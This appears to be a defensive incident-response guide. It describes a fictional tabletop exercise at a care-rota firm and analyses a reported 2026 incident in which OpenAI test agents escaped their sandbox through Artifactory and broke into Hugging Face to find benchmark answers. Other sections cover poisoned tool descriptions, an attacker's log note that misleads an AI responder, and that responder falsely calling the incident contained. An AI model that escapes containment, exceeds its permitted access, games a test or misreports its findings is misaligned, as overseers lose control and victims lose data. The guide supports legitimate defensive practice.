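| Wed 6, 11:05 | Using Dana's token, the attacker adds a tool server, changelog-helper, to her fix for a date error. A colleague approves the whole change | Code repository |
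| Wed 6 to Fri 8 | Six laptops, including Dana's, and the nightly build job load the server | Laptop settings, build logs |
| Sat 9, 02:14 | The server's new tool description leads the build job's agent to read the deployment key through an honest server and pass it on | Build log, which has the tool calls but not the description |
| Sun 10, 23:40 | The attacker uses the deployment key to create another key, called backup-sync | Cloud log |
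| Tue 12, 09:40 | The attacker starts copying care workers' records at 200 a minute. Each request carries a note about "approved migration, change 4471" | Cloud log |
| Tue 12, 09:53 | The AI responder accepts the note, closes the alert and saves the migration as approved | AI responder's own log |

The attacker never reached the key that signs releases, and no release contains hostile code. A colleague's agent read the false error report on 8 January but didn't run the command.

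The exercise takes place on Tuesday 12 January, and the incident runs in real time, even during the break. A log search takes five minutes and a phone call takes two, so the engineer waits that long before giving each answer. Laptop records are kept for only seven days, so the evidence from Dana's machine expires at 10:32, in the middle of the exercise.

### Timings and injects

The briefing lasts ten minutes. Play runs from 09:10 to 10:35 and from 10:45 to 11:25, and the debrief takes the last 35 minutes. CISA's *Dams Sector Active Shooter Tabletop Exercise* (2023) runs four hours from welcome to close, with three modules of about an hour each, but allows only 25 minutes for the discussion afterwards. Wrenfold's players need a longer debrief because they have to compare their decisions with a week of hidden events.

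| Time | Who receives it | What it says | What is true | Decision to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Owner of the coding agents | Last week's fix for a date error also changed an agent settings file | The attacker added that change | File a bug or open an incident |
| 09:18 | Dana | The repository names her as the author, but she doesn't remember editing the settings | She wrote only the date fix | Whether to suspend her token before the noon release |
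| 09:30 | Security analyst | Three laptops have an unapproved tool server, changelog-helper | Three more laptops and the build job have it too | Remove one server or stop every coding agent |
| 09:42 | Security analyst | Dana's agent ran a command from an error report on 5 January | The package it installed is still running | Wipe the laptop so that Dana can work, or preserve it |
| 09:55 | Security analyst | The AI responder has closed an alert about bulk reads of care workers' records, citing an approved migration | The attacker wrote the note, and the copying continues | Accept the closure or check it |
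| 10:05 | Chief operating officer | Customers need the noon release, which corrects overtime pay | The release is clean, but its build job ran the hostile server | Ship or hold |
| 10:15 | Cloud lead | The head of engineering, who approves production revocations, is in a meeting until 10:45 | The attacker holds the deployment key and backup-sync | Wait, or use the exception in the plan |
| 10:32 | Security analyst, if nobody saved the records | The network records from 5 January have expired | They were the only proof of what left Dana's laptop | What the company can still say about that day |
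| 10:48 | Security analyst | The AI responder's model refuses to analyse the attacker's package and command log | A safety filter is blocking the material | Use another model, hire outside help or read it by hand |
| 10:58 | Incident lead | The owner of the coding agents has stopped answering her phone | Only her account can change the setting for all agents | Who can stop or restart agents without her |
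| 11:06 | Support lead | A care home wants to know by 11:20 whether its workers' bank details are safe | The copying continues until someone revokes backup-sync | What to tell the customer |
| 11:16 | Incident lead | The AI responder calls the incident contained and recommends restarting the agents | It never read the attacker's package or command log | What to check before a restart |

The first inject, a stray edit to a settings file, is deliberately dull and easy to leave for later. If the team opens the file, they could find the tool server twenty minutes early.

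The 10:48 refusal is realistic. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models' safety filters blocked the company's attempts to analyse a real attacker's commands. Its responders used an open model on their own machines instead, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. If Wrenfold's players offer to read the command log by hand, the engineer can tell them that it has 4,000 entries, which would take about 33 hours to read at 30 seconds each.

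At 10:58, the person playing the owner of the coding agents stops speaking and moves away from the table, because players often keep consulting an "absent" colleague who is still sitting next to them.

### Two teams at three decisions

Suppose that two teams, Ash and Birch, play the exercise in separate rooms.

**The tool server, 09:30.** Ash's cloud lead wonders how three people all installed the same obscure program and asks to see the project's settings. The file from the first inject contains the entry for changelog-helper. At 09:34, the incident lead says that an outsider may be controlling the agents, opens an incident and has the owner stop every agent, including the one in the build job. Developers complain. The owner disappears at 10:58, but this does little harm because she has already changed the setting.

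Birch treats the server as a breach of the software policy. The analyst deletes it from the three laptops and asks the developers to restart their agents. At 09:44, the engineer reports that the server is back on one laptop because the project's settings started it again. Birch opens an incident at 09:51, but only for the laptops.

**The closed alert, 09:55.** Both analysts ask for the raw log, which is good practice, and find the note about change 4471. Birch's analyst takes the note as confirmation and leaves the alert closed. But the AI responder based its conclusion on that same note, so the note isn't independent confirmation.

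In Ash's room, the chief operating officer asks who approved the migration. The cloud lead looks in the change register and finds no change 4471. A second search shows that the build job's deployment key created backup-sync late on Sunday. Ash reopens the alert at 10:08.

**The missing approver, 10:15.** Ash knows that customer data is leaving, so the exception in the plan applies, but the incident lead takes five minutes to find it. At 10:20, she orders the cloud lead to revoke both keys, which interrupts the rota service for 40 minutes.

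Birch wants to revoke the deployment key as a precaution, but waits for approval because there is no evidence that data is leaving. That is a reasonable reading of the plan, given what the team believes. Approval arrives at 10:45, and the cloud lead revokes the key at 10:47. Nobody asks whether that key had created others, so backup-sync still works. The care home's question exposes the mistake, because the support lead refuses to say that the bank details are safe without proof. The analyst reopens the alert, and Birch revokes backup-sync at 11:12.

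The attacker copies records for 40 minutes in Ash's exercise and 92 minutes in Birch's. At 200 records a minute, that affects 8,000 care workers in Ash's exercise and 18,400 in Birch's.

### Four measures

The evaluator times each decision and notes who made it and why. CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) also has evaluators record how the players reached the decision, what resulted and who is responsible for any solution. It warns that taking long notes can cause an evaluator to miss the discussion, so a printed sheet with the twelve injects and a space beside each is enough.

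**Time to recognise** is the time from the first clue (09:10) until the incident lead says that an outsider may be directing an agent or using its credentials.

**Time to revoke access** = time of the order that revokes the last credential the attacker has used − time of recognition.

The attacker used three credentials: Dana's repository token, the deployment key and backup-sync. An order counts only if the player names who will carry it out and says how they will confirm that the credential has stopped working.

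**Share of reachable credentials identified** = credentials the team names ÷ credentials within the attacker's reach.

The second group has 16 credentials. Each of the six laptops has a repository token and a cloud test key, which makes 12. The build job holds the deployment key and a token for publishing releases, one developer's laptop also has a database password, and the last is backup-sync, which the attacker created. A team could reach 100% by announcing that it will revoke everything, so the evaluator gives credit only for a named credential or a search that would find it.

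A real team won't have the list of 16. In the attack on Hugging Face, a simple log search found only 25% of the stolen secrets because the attacker had encoded the rest, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A plain count also gives a test key the same weight as one that controls live systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* mentions a single stored secret that contained 136 keys, which a hurried team might have listed as one item.

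**Share of the AI responder's claims checked** = claims the team compares with independent raw evidence ÷ claims in the AI responder's messages.

The two messages in this exercise contain six claims that a record can settle.

| Time | Claim | Truth | Record to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:55 | The company approved change 4471 | False | Change register |
| 09:55 | The platform team created backup-sync | False | Cloud record of the key's creation |
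| 09:55 | The requests came from the usual cloud region | True, but the attacker rented a machine there | Cloud access log |
| 09:55 | The requests didn't include bank details | False | Cloud access log |
| 11:16 | Six laptops ran the tool server | True | Laptop settings and history |
| 11:16 | Only Dana's agent read the false error report | False | Agent transcripts |

Evidence is independent if the attacker couldn't have written the relevant part of it. The attacker could have written the note in the access log, so the note doesn't count as a check on the first claim. The same log can still show which records the attacker read.

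### Scoring Ash and Birch

HSEEP's *Collecting Data Using Exercise Evaluation Guides*, from FEMA's exercise programme, uses four ratings: performed without challenge (P), with some challenges (S), with major challenges (M), and unable to be performed (U). The Transportation Research Board's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026) uses essentially the same scale. These ratings leave a lot to the evaluator's judgement, so a company should set numerical targets for them before the exercise. HSEEP's *Developing Exercise Evaluation Guides* (2013) recommends drawing the targets from existing plans and earlier after-action reports.

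For Wrenfold, a team earns a P for completing a timed task within 30 minutes, an S for completing it within 60 and an M for taking longer. When the score is based on the share of items identified or checked, at least 90% earns a P, at least 70% an S and anything lower an M. A team that never completes the task, or identifies or checks nothing, gets a U.

| Measure | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise | 09:34 − 09:10 = 24 minutes (P) | 09:51 − 09:10 = 41 minutes (S) |
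| Time to revoke access | 10:20 − 09:34 = 46 minutes (S) | 11:12 − 09:51 = 81 minutes (M) |
| Reachable credentials identified | 13 ÷ 16 = 81% (S) | 8 ÷ 16 = 50% (M) |
| AI responder's claims checked | 5 ÷ 6 = 83% (S) | 2 ÷ 6 = 33% (M) |

Ash missed the database password and both credentials on a laptop that was switched off. Birch listed the deployment key, the credentials on three laptops and, eventually, backup-sync. Birch checked two claims, both more than an hour after the AI responder made them. The share of claims checked doesn't show that delay, so the evaluator should write down the time of each check.

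Averaging the four results would hide the most useful findings. Ash did well overall, but the three credentials it missed might still let the attacker back in. The ratings also cover only what was discussed, so Ash's S for revocation still needs a test on real systems.

Evaluators score the team as a whole. *Exercise Evaluation Guide (EEG) Template* (Miller, 2024) says that they don't assess individual players. If the after-action report named Birch's analyst as the person who trusted the false note, the next analyst might be less willing to think aloud. The report only needs to record the role and what the plan told that person to do.

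### What a 30-minute wait costs

Teams often accept a half-hour delay because it sounds short. But when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the intrusion produced more than 17,000 recorded events in about four days, according to SANS, a security training company. That averages roughly 90 events every half hour.

17,000 ÷ (4 × 24) ≈ 177 events an hour

177 × 0.5 ≈ 90 events during a 30-minute wait

More exact figures give a slightly lower answer. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts 17,613 actions. Schneier (2026) quotes the company's start and end times in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, and they are just under 108 hours apart. That is 163 actions an hour, or about 82 in half an hour.

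But the attack's rate varied widely from day to day, according to noze's counts, and the first and last days were incomplete.

| July 2026 | Actions | Average in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 88 |
| 10 | 1,135 | 24 |
| 11 | 7,677 | 160 |
| 12 | 3,892 | 81 |
| 13 (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 40 |

A half-hour wait on 11 July would have allowed nearly seven times as many actions as one on 10 July. Even the daily averages smooth out bursts within a day. The attackers' agents also spent the first two days outside Hugging Face's systems, where its staff couldn't have stopped them by revoking a key.

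The number of actions is a poor measure of harm. On 11 July, the agents gained full control of one machine at 19:53, connected it to the company's private network at 21:23 and got administrator access to several groups of servers at 22:43. That last step would have happened during a wait from 22:20 to 22:50, and it mattered more than hundreds of routine searches. At Wrenfold, the attacker needed only one request to create backup-sync on Sunday night.

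Attacks led by a person can also be quick. SC Media's *Human attacker uses AI agents to breach enterprise network* describes one that took less than ten hours, so a 30-minute wait would have taken up more than a twentieth of that time.

The average is useful for persuading executives that approval has a downside, but players deciding whether to wait need to know what the attacker could do next. For Wrenfold, the facilitator can tell them that another 30 minutes of copying exposes 6,000 more care workers, and that a single request could create a key the team doesn't know about. The players can then compare those risks with the harm from interrupting the rota service.

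### The debrief and the retest

The facilitator spends the first five minutes of the debrief going through the true timeline. The players then have ten minutes to discuss whether they met the objectives, what went well and which gaps remain, using the questions in CISA's handbook. They spend ten minutes tracing the two worst failures to their causes and the last ten assigning actions. After the players leave, the facilitator and evaluator compare notes.

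CISA advises evaluators to trace each failure to its origin. Birch left backup-sync active because nobody looked for keys that the deployment key had created. Nobody looked because the revocation procedure doesn't include that check, which Wrenfold left out because it wrote the procedure for employees' passwords, and those can't create other passwords. Changing the procedure addresses the cause, and an engineer can test the change, whereas "Be more careful with keys" would be a useless action.

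| Failure | Action | Owner | Deadline | Retest on real systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team missed a key created by another key | Add a search for such keys to the revocation procedure | Cloud lead | 29 January | An engineer uses a test key to create a decoy, and the person on call has 15 minutes to find and revoke both |
| The AI responder closed an alert because of an attacker's note | Stop it from closing alerts about customer data | Head of security | 22 January | Testers trigger such an alert with a harmless false note and confirm that it stays open |
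| The deleted tool server came back | Build one search that covers laptops, project settings and build jobs | Owner of the coding agents | 12 February | Testers install a harmless server in five places, one of them on a laptop that is switched off |
| The team waited 30 minutes for approval | Name a second approver and set a five-minute limit | Chief operating officer | 22 January | Someone phones both approvers without warning, once in the evening, and times their answers |
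| Only one person could stop the agents | Give two more people access to the setting | Owner of the coding agents | 29 January | One of them stops the agents on a test project while the owner is away |
| The hosted model refused the attack material | Prepare a model on the company's own machines | Head of security | 26 February | An analyst uses it to decode a recorded attack and compares the result with a known answer |

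The last retest should also measure capacity. SANS suggests that companies ask whether they could investigate twenty thousand commands, and considers them ready if they can build a coherent timeline in days rather than weeks. A model that handles a short sample well might still be too slow for a log of that size.

The retests need the same safeguards as a red-team rehearsal. Phoning the approvers takes little enough effort to do the same week. Stopping the agents on a test project may not reveal what would break in a company-wide stop, so Wrenfold should eventually test that too, at a quiet time announced in advance.

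Teams can easily lose track of corrective actions, even after a good discussion. According to Legis1, a site that covers the US Congress, government auditors found in May 2020 that FEMA had no formal way to track them. Its parent department then introduced a system with completion dates. Wrenfold needs only a list showing each action and its retest results, which the chief operating officer reviews each month.

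The owner of an action shouldn't run its retest, because they know where the decoy is and want the test to pass. The action is complete only when the retest passes, even if the procedure has already been edited. If the person on call takes 26 minutes to find the decoy key, the cloud lead has to find out why, set a new date and arrange another test.

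## What exercises and real incidents reveal about response plans

Articles about AI incidents tend to list the same weaknesses in response plans: companies don't know which agents they run, nobody is sure who is allowed to stop one, and replacing stolen keys takes too long. These claims are plausible, but many of the articles come from firms that sell monitoring, advice or training.

Real incidents are the strongest evidence, because people had to do the work under pressure and a missing procedure had consequences. But most accounts come from the companies involved, and one company may not resemble another. Exercise results could cover more organisations, but companies have good reason not to publish after-action reports, which list their weak points. Surveys reach many more people but record only what they believe. For example, 60% of Stack Overflow's respondents said they blocked unapproved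 changes by agents, but nobody tested whether the blocks worked. Practitioners' impressions are the weakest evidence. A consultant may well have seen the same failure at twenty clients, but readers can't check the number or find out how many other clients did well.

### CISA's exercises in 2024

In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 people from government agencies and technology companies spent four hours on a three-module scenario. A second exercise in September simulated an incident in the financial sector. CISA used both to develop its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and what the agency does with it.

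The organisers' main lesson was therefore about cooperation between organisations. The playbook doesn't record how any participant's own response plan performed, so it can't support claims about common gaps in those plans. Both exercises also took place before Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024, and few companies at the time of the exercises had coding agents that could do much without supervision.

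More recent guidance covers agents. In July 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, urged companies to hold an exercise on AI agents within the quarter. Its suggested scenarios include a company's own agent attacking someone else, a model refusing to help investigators, and several serious breaches happening at once. It recommended these scenarios because of an intrusion that had ended two weeks earlier.

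### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of challenges that measures how well models can find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, with their usual safeguards against hacking reduced, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. They got out through flaws in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the challenges, and broke in to look for them.

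No outside attacker directed the agents or planted text for them to read, so the incident is good evidence of how two companies responded to a fast attack, but not of how they would handle poisoned evidence or a malicious tool server.

The agents entered through the Hugging Face service that automatically opens published datasets to prepare them for display. They published a dataset that made a server return its own settings, including secret keys, and used a second technique to run commands on the servers. The times below are from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, except those for the administrator access and the final action, which are from noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline.

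| July 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Saturday 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns its keys to the agents |
| Saturday 11, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a server |
| Saturday 11, 22:43 | They gain administrator access to several groups of servers |
| Monday 13, 00:50 | They download private source code |
| Monday 13, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face's staff cut network access |
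| Thursday 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| Friday 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected |
| Sunday 19, 12:03 | An alert warns OpenAI about activity in its own systems |
| Monday 20 | The two companies connect their investigations |
| Tuesday 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' role |

The agents had almost 58 hours between obtaining the first keys and their last recorded action, most of them over a weekend.

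### Alerts that reached nobody

Several layers of Hugging Face's security systems detected the intrusion, according to noze, but nothing connected the signals or raised their severity while the attack was developing. SANS also reports, from a debrief with the company, that the alerts arrived at the wrong severity over a weekend and nobody on call was paged.

Hugging Face sounded more positive in its first disclosure, crediting an AI system that sorts security alerts with connecting the signals and revealing the compromise. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals late. Hugging Face published the disclosure on a Thursday and dated the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day.

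Paging someone early could have made a large difference. A responder paged an hour after the agents' first command would have had more than five and a half hours before the agents gained administrator access to the groups of servers. They would still have had to recognise the attack, which wasn't easy. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the agents' actions failed, and a failed request to a public website is normally unimportant. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying it had to correlate "thousands of low-signal events" while the agents kept trying new routes.

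Rating each of those events low severity was defensible, but having no rule to raise the severity when many occurred together was a mistake. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, recommends keeping alerts for a few outcomes that matter however the attacker achieves them, such as a data-processing program suddenly opening a command line or a server's key being used from an unfamiliar place. Elastic tested its correlation tool on mock data based on the published accounts, so it hasn't shown that its rules would have caught the real attack in time.

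Most tabletop exercises would miss this failure because they begin with an analyst receiving an alert. A designer can instead give the players forty low-severity alerts from a Saturday and ask who would have seen them before Monday.

### Models that refused to help

The commercial models that refused to help Hugging Face's investigators were Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze. Their safety filters treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

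The team instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to decode the agents' disguised messages and help build the timeline. Hugging Face estimates that this work took hours rather than the usual days.

Safety filters can't easily distinguish incident responders from criminals, because either could submit attack code and ask for an explanation, and a criminal can easily claim to be a responder. Hugging Face says its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on commercial models. A provider could check a customer's identity and purpose and then relax the filter for that account, but the customer has to arrange this before an incident. Gadi Evron, who edited the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, recommends having access to both capable commercial models and downloadable ones.

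Advice on the fallback model differs, even within SANS. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, cites Hugging Face's locally run model as the example and tells companies to test one before they need it. SANS's readiness page advises most companies to rent capacity from a provider they have approved beforehand rather than buy the hardware. Renting is cheaper and should avoid the refusals if the provider adds no filter of its own. But it sends the attack records, including any stolen keys they contain, outside the company. Hugging Face counted keeping them inside as a second benefit of its approach. A company that rents should revoke those keys before it uploads the logs.

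Hugging Face's team also acknowledged that it hadn't checked GLM-5.2 for hidden behaviour before relying on it. Skipping the check was reasonable in an emergency, but a company choosing a fallback in advance has time to do it.

### False signs of an intruder

The agents were trying to solve hacking challenges, so they left pieces of challenge code on Hugging Face's servers that looked very much like a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a machine. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of an article from The Register, reports that responders struggled to tell the challenge code from a real rootkit and rebuilt systems when in doubt. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies.

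The logs were also confusing, with thousands of lines of incoherent text. The agents often repeated steps that had already worked, perhaps because several were working in parallel or had lost track of earlier results. An expert attack might be followed by a pointless command. These oddities helped convince the responders that they weren't dealing with a person, and exercise designers can use them to make a log more realistic. The agents also left behind some of the keys they had used to encrypt files, which made part of the investigation easier.

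The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists rebuilding among the measures that worked, and Lee, one of its authors, argues that it is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly fictional. This is usually good advice for a single server, but rebuilding a third of a company depends on having clean copies and automated instructions for installing them, and many companies have servers that somebody set up by hand years ago. A team without those copies would have had to investigate every suspicious file or accept some risk. In an exercise, players who choose to rebuild should name the last system they rebuilt and how long it took.

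As far as either company can tell, the agents were not trying to mislead anyone. But an attacker could plant the same sort of code to trick a victim into shutting down healthy systems.

### How many actions there were

Published figures for the attack range from 17,000 to "tens of thousands", mostly because of rounding and the accounts' different dates.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
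| Hugging Face, 16 July | More than 17,000 | Recorded events, in the first disclosure |
| Hugging Face, 27 July | About 17,600, in about 6,280 clusters | Actions recovered for the full timeline |
| Hugging Face's replay page | 17,613 | The same actions, without rounding |
| SANS's readiness page | About 20,000 | Commands, described as approximate |

The first disclosure gives the figure of 17,000 and also mentions "tens of thousands of automated actions", which seems to be a loose description rather than a separate count. The best figure is 17,613, from Hugging Face's replay of the incident. Schneier quotes the company as saying it retrieved only some of the agents' logs, so the real total was probably higher.

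For planning a response, 17,613 is also too high in one respect, because it includes 4,914 actions from 9 and 10 July, before keys were taken from any Hugging Face server. The other 12,699 date from 11 July onwards, and some of those took place on other companies' machines. For a designer estimating how much evidence a victim might find on its own systems, 12,699 is a better starting point.

Accounts also differ on the pace of the attack. Red Sky Alliance reports two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and an intense fourth day, while SANS describes three quiet days followed by a parallel attack. In Hugging Face's daily counts, activity peaked on the third day and was also high on the first. The daily counts are more reliable because they come from the reconstructed log, whereas the post-mortem was based on a meeting on 23 July, before the timeline was ready. The true pattern makes a harder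 exercise scenario because the busiest day was a Saturday.

### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board with other agents, and saw internet access that the rules didn't allow. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

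The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it failed on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that someone had created an unauthorised account and taken administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the flaw. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached a public website again at 00:06 on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A practitioner quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) calls the failure to prepare for further attacks on Artifactory "nothing short of negligence". Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were, and OpenAI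 reports that the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the message board's significance. But by 5 July, responders had evidence of a full compromise by the company's own agents. Resuming the tests two days later, with a fix aimed mainly at the known route, was a poor decision even given what they knew then.

Stopping the agents also took time after OpenAI noticed them on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine outside their container. OpenAI stopped the tests shortly after investigating the alert, so responders probably spent most of the delay working out what was happening. An exercise that tests only who has the authority to stop the agents would leave out that investigation.

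### SANS's nine questions

SANS turned the incident into nine questions for security teams. They are more useful than most checklists because teams can time or verify the answers to nearly all of them. The right-hand column lists suggested ways to do so.

| Topic | What SANS asks, in short | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Would a slow attack at 2 a.m. on a Saturday get someone paged within an hour? | Trigger harmless alerts one Saturday |
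| Investigation | How soon could you build one timeline from a quarter's worth of evidence? | Time analysts on a recorded attack |
| Identity | What has a randomly chosen service account done in 90 days, and what can it reach? | Pick one and start a clock |
| Credentials | How long does it take to replace every credential? | Replace all those for one system |
| Model access | Could you switch models if your provider refused? | Switch, using real attack code |
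| Agent privilege | Do the limits on your agents hold? | Have an agent attempt a forbidden action in a test project |
| Artifact integrity | Can you prove that nobody altered your files? | Compare a released package with a clean build |
| Vendor incident | Does the plan cover a supplier's test that breaks into your systems? | Phone the supplier's emergency contact |
| Exercising | Have you practised two serious incidents in one week? | Look up the last exercise |

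SANS's page matches the gaps to SANS courses. The questions can still be useful, but a "no" shouldn't automatically lead to a purchase. A team that can't reach anyone on a Saturday may only need a different alert setting and an on-call rota.

According to the same page, AI attacks move about 47 times as fast as people when gaining privileges and spreading between systems. SANS produced the figure by combining research from three other organisations. It doesn't describe this attack, so a designer should use the times in the Hugging Face record instead.

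### How well the evidence supports six common gaps

The published advice returns repeatedly to six gaps. The evidence for them varies a lot.

| Gap | What the claim mainly rests on | Support |
|---|---|---|
| No list of agents and tool servers | Consultants and vendors | Weak |
| Unclear authority to shut agents down | One company's account of its own incident | Moderate |
| Untested credential rotation | Two incidents | Good |
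| Missing agent logs | Research on what AI companies store, and vendors | Moderate |
| No fallback for the AI responder | One incident and one set of tests | Good for refusals only |
| No plan for an incident at a supplier | Incidents for the danger, practitioners for the gap in plans | Moderate |

**Companies may not have a list of their agents and tool servers.** The Cloud Security Alliance wants companies to inventory their high-risk agents within a week, which assumes that they don't already have such a list. One piece of firm evidence comes from OpenAI, where staff had reported by 23 July that all work involving the research models was shut down, but on 29 July found another copy still running. If a leading AI company could overlook a running copy during an emergency, an ordinary company could easily overlook a tool server on a contractor's laptop, though this is an inference from an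 unusual organisation. Only consultants and vendors claim to know how many companies lack an inventory, so an exercise designer should check whether a company has one before assuming that it doesn't.

**Unclear authority.** The decision on 27 June is the best evidence that authority was unclear, although it may have had more to do with criteria than with authority. The on-call staff apparently felt able to give advice, but they had no rule for stopping the test if an agent scanned the network. OpenAI has since said that it is writing severity levels that trigger escalation, and that it plans to clarify who decides on pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying others and restoring service. The plan to clarify these decisions suggests that not everybody knew who made them. Lee's summary of the post-mortem also calls for named human owners and shutdown authority agreed in advance.

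**Untested credential rotation.** In the Cline case, the maintainers revoked the wrong publishing token, and eight days later an attacker used the one they should have revoked. OpenAI's account describes the theft of a signing key, which is more dangerous than an ordinary password because its holder can create new credentials at will. Agents stole the key from Artifactory on 13 July. On 19 July, agents from a different model found a copy that the first group had left in a storage area anyone on the system could read, and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI hadn't yet detected the theft, so the key's survival was as much a failure of detection as of rotation. The agents found a signing key at Hugging Face too. A drill that replaces only passwords would miss signing keys, so the person running it should ask what each system uses to sign its tokens.

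**Missing agent logs.** Constellation Research considers poor visibility of agents' actions the main lesson of the intrusion. The incident only partly supports this. As the victim, Hugging Face could never have expected to hold the attackers' transcripts. It obtained some by luck, from an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts about its own agents, and its staff had seen the message board, but nobody connected these signs in time. Ezell and colleagues' work on how briefly AI companies may keep records is more direct evidence for missing logs.

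**No fallback for the AI responder.** Refusals can stop an investigation, as Hugging Face found, and Wang and colleagues saw a similar refusal on one of their ten test machines. Neither case involved an AI responder that attackers had poisoned. A second model solves the problem of refusals, but it would read the same planted log entries and might well be misled by them too. When the evidence is poisoned, the fallback has to be people with access to the original records. No published incident has tested whether a security team could work that way for a week.

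**No plan for a supplier's incident**

Nobody at Hugging Face had reason to expect an attack from a customer. The two companies connected their investigations a week after the intrusion ended, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and got in touch. They made the match using the credentials, the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI was investigating. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the server name and the account in its own evidence.

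The incident also involved other organisations. The agents ran their attack from a program that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored files in an account that belonged to a user of another service. A response plan should therefore specify which details a company may share on the first day with an organisation it doesn't know, and who can approve sharing them. A facilitator can practise this by putting two groups in separate rooms, one playing the attacked company and the other the supplier, giving each half of the evidence, and timing how long they take to compare a single account name.

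Most of the published lessons have a common origin. Lee co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem and summarised it for SANS. The post-mortem drew on Hugging Face's responders and a meeting of nearly 700 security executives, and SANS's questions came from a debrief with Hugging Face. A measure that all of these recommend therefore has support closer to that of one source than of three independent ones.

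### An untested recommendation about decoys

The post-mortem also recommends planting decoys, such as fake accounts and keys, throughout a company's systems. SANS argues that a careful person would avoid a decoy, but an agent issuing thousands of commands would trigger one within the first hour.

At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, tested them and shared them with other agents. A decoy among the tokens could have raised an alarm almost 19 hours before the first server returned its keys. However, agents that take care to avoid damage may also learn to avoid such traps. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that these agents made every destructive request to the cloud as a dry run, which simulates the action without performing it.

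Hugging Face had no decoys in place, so the incident doesn't show whether they work. They are still easy enough to try, and a company can plant decoy credentials in a rehearsed attack and count how many its own agent uses.

### Whether exercises improve later performance

Good evidence that teams respond better after a tabletop exercise is hard to find. For *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), Vykopal and colleagues examined 140 papers and selected 14 for detailed study. Most described exercises with a fixed sequence of events, and most didn't systematically collect data on what participants had learned. Satisfaction is easier to measure, but people who enjoyed an exercise may still make mistakes in a real incident, such as revoking the wrong key.

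Newer tools haven't yet improved the evidence. *AgentBnB* (2025), by Anwar and Liu, describes a browser version of the card game Backdoors & Breaches in which language models play the teammates and offer hints. In a pilot, four graduate students each played alone and reported being more inclined to use it than the physical cards. A short quiz couldn't show whether they had learned anything, because the scores were already close to the maximum.

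Four students are too few to establish even a preference. If each were equally likely to favour either version, all four would favour the new one about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). The pilot also tested solo play, whereas most problems in a real response arise between people. It is a reasonable first trial of the software, but it provides no evidence about incident response.

A better study would randomly assign half of a group of teams to an exercise and then, a month later, give every team an unannounced drill on a different attack. Suppose that the time to revoke a stolen key varies between teams with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and that the exercise saves 15 minutes on average. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 28 teams in each half:

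2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 15)² ≈ 28

Few companies have 56 response teams, but an industry association could recruit them.

The lack of such studies weakens the claim that exercises train people more than it weakens the claim that exercises find faults in plans. For example, giving more people access to the setting that stops Wrenfold's agents is worthwhile whether or not anyone learned a lasting skill.

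A sceptic can still object that teams only get better at the simulation. After one session with a poisoned log, players will check every note about an approved migration because they know the facilitator likes that trick. Their second score will be better, and the company may conclude that it is safer. The players may also have come to expect that the attacker will always leave a clue and that the evidence will always arrive in time, neither of which is certain in a real incident.

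Much of this objection doesn't apply to drills on real systems. A team can't complete a timed search for a decoy key, like the one in Wrenfold's retests, by describing what it would do. The result doesn't depend on guessing the author's intentions, and the company can repeat the drill with different staff at a different hour.

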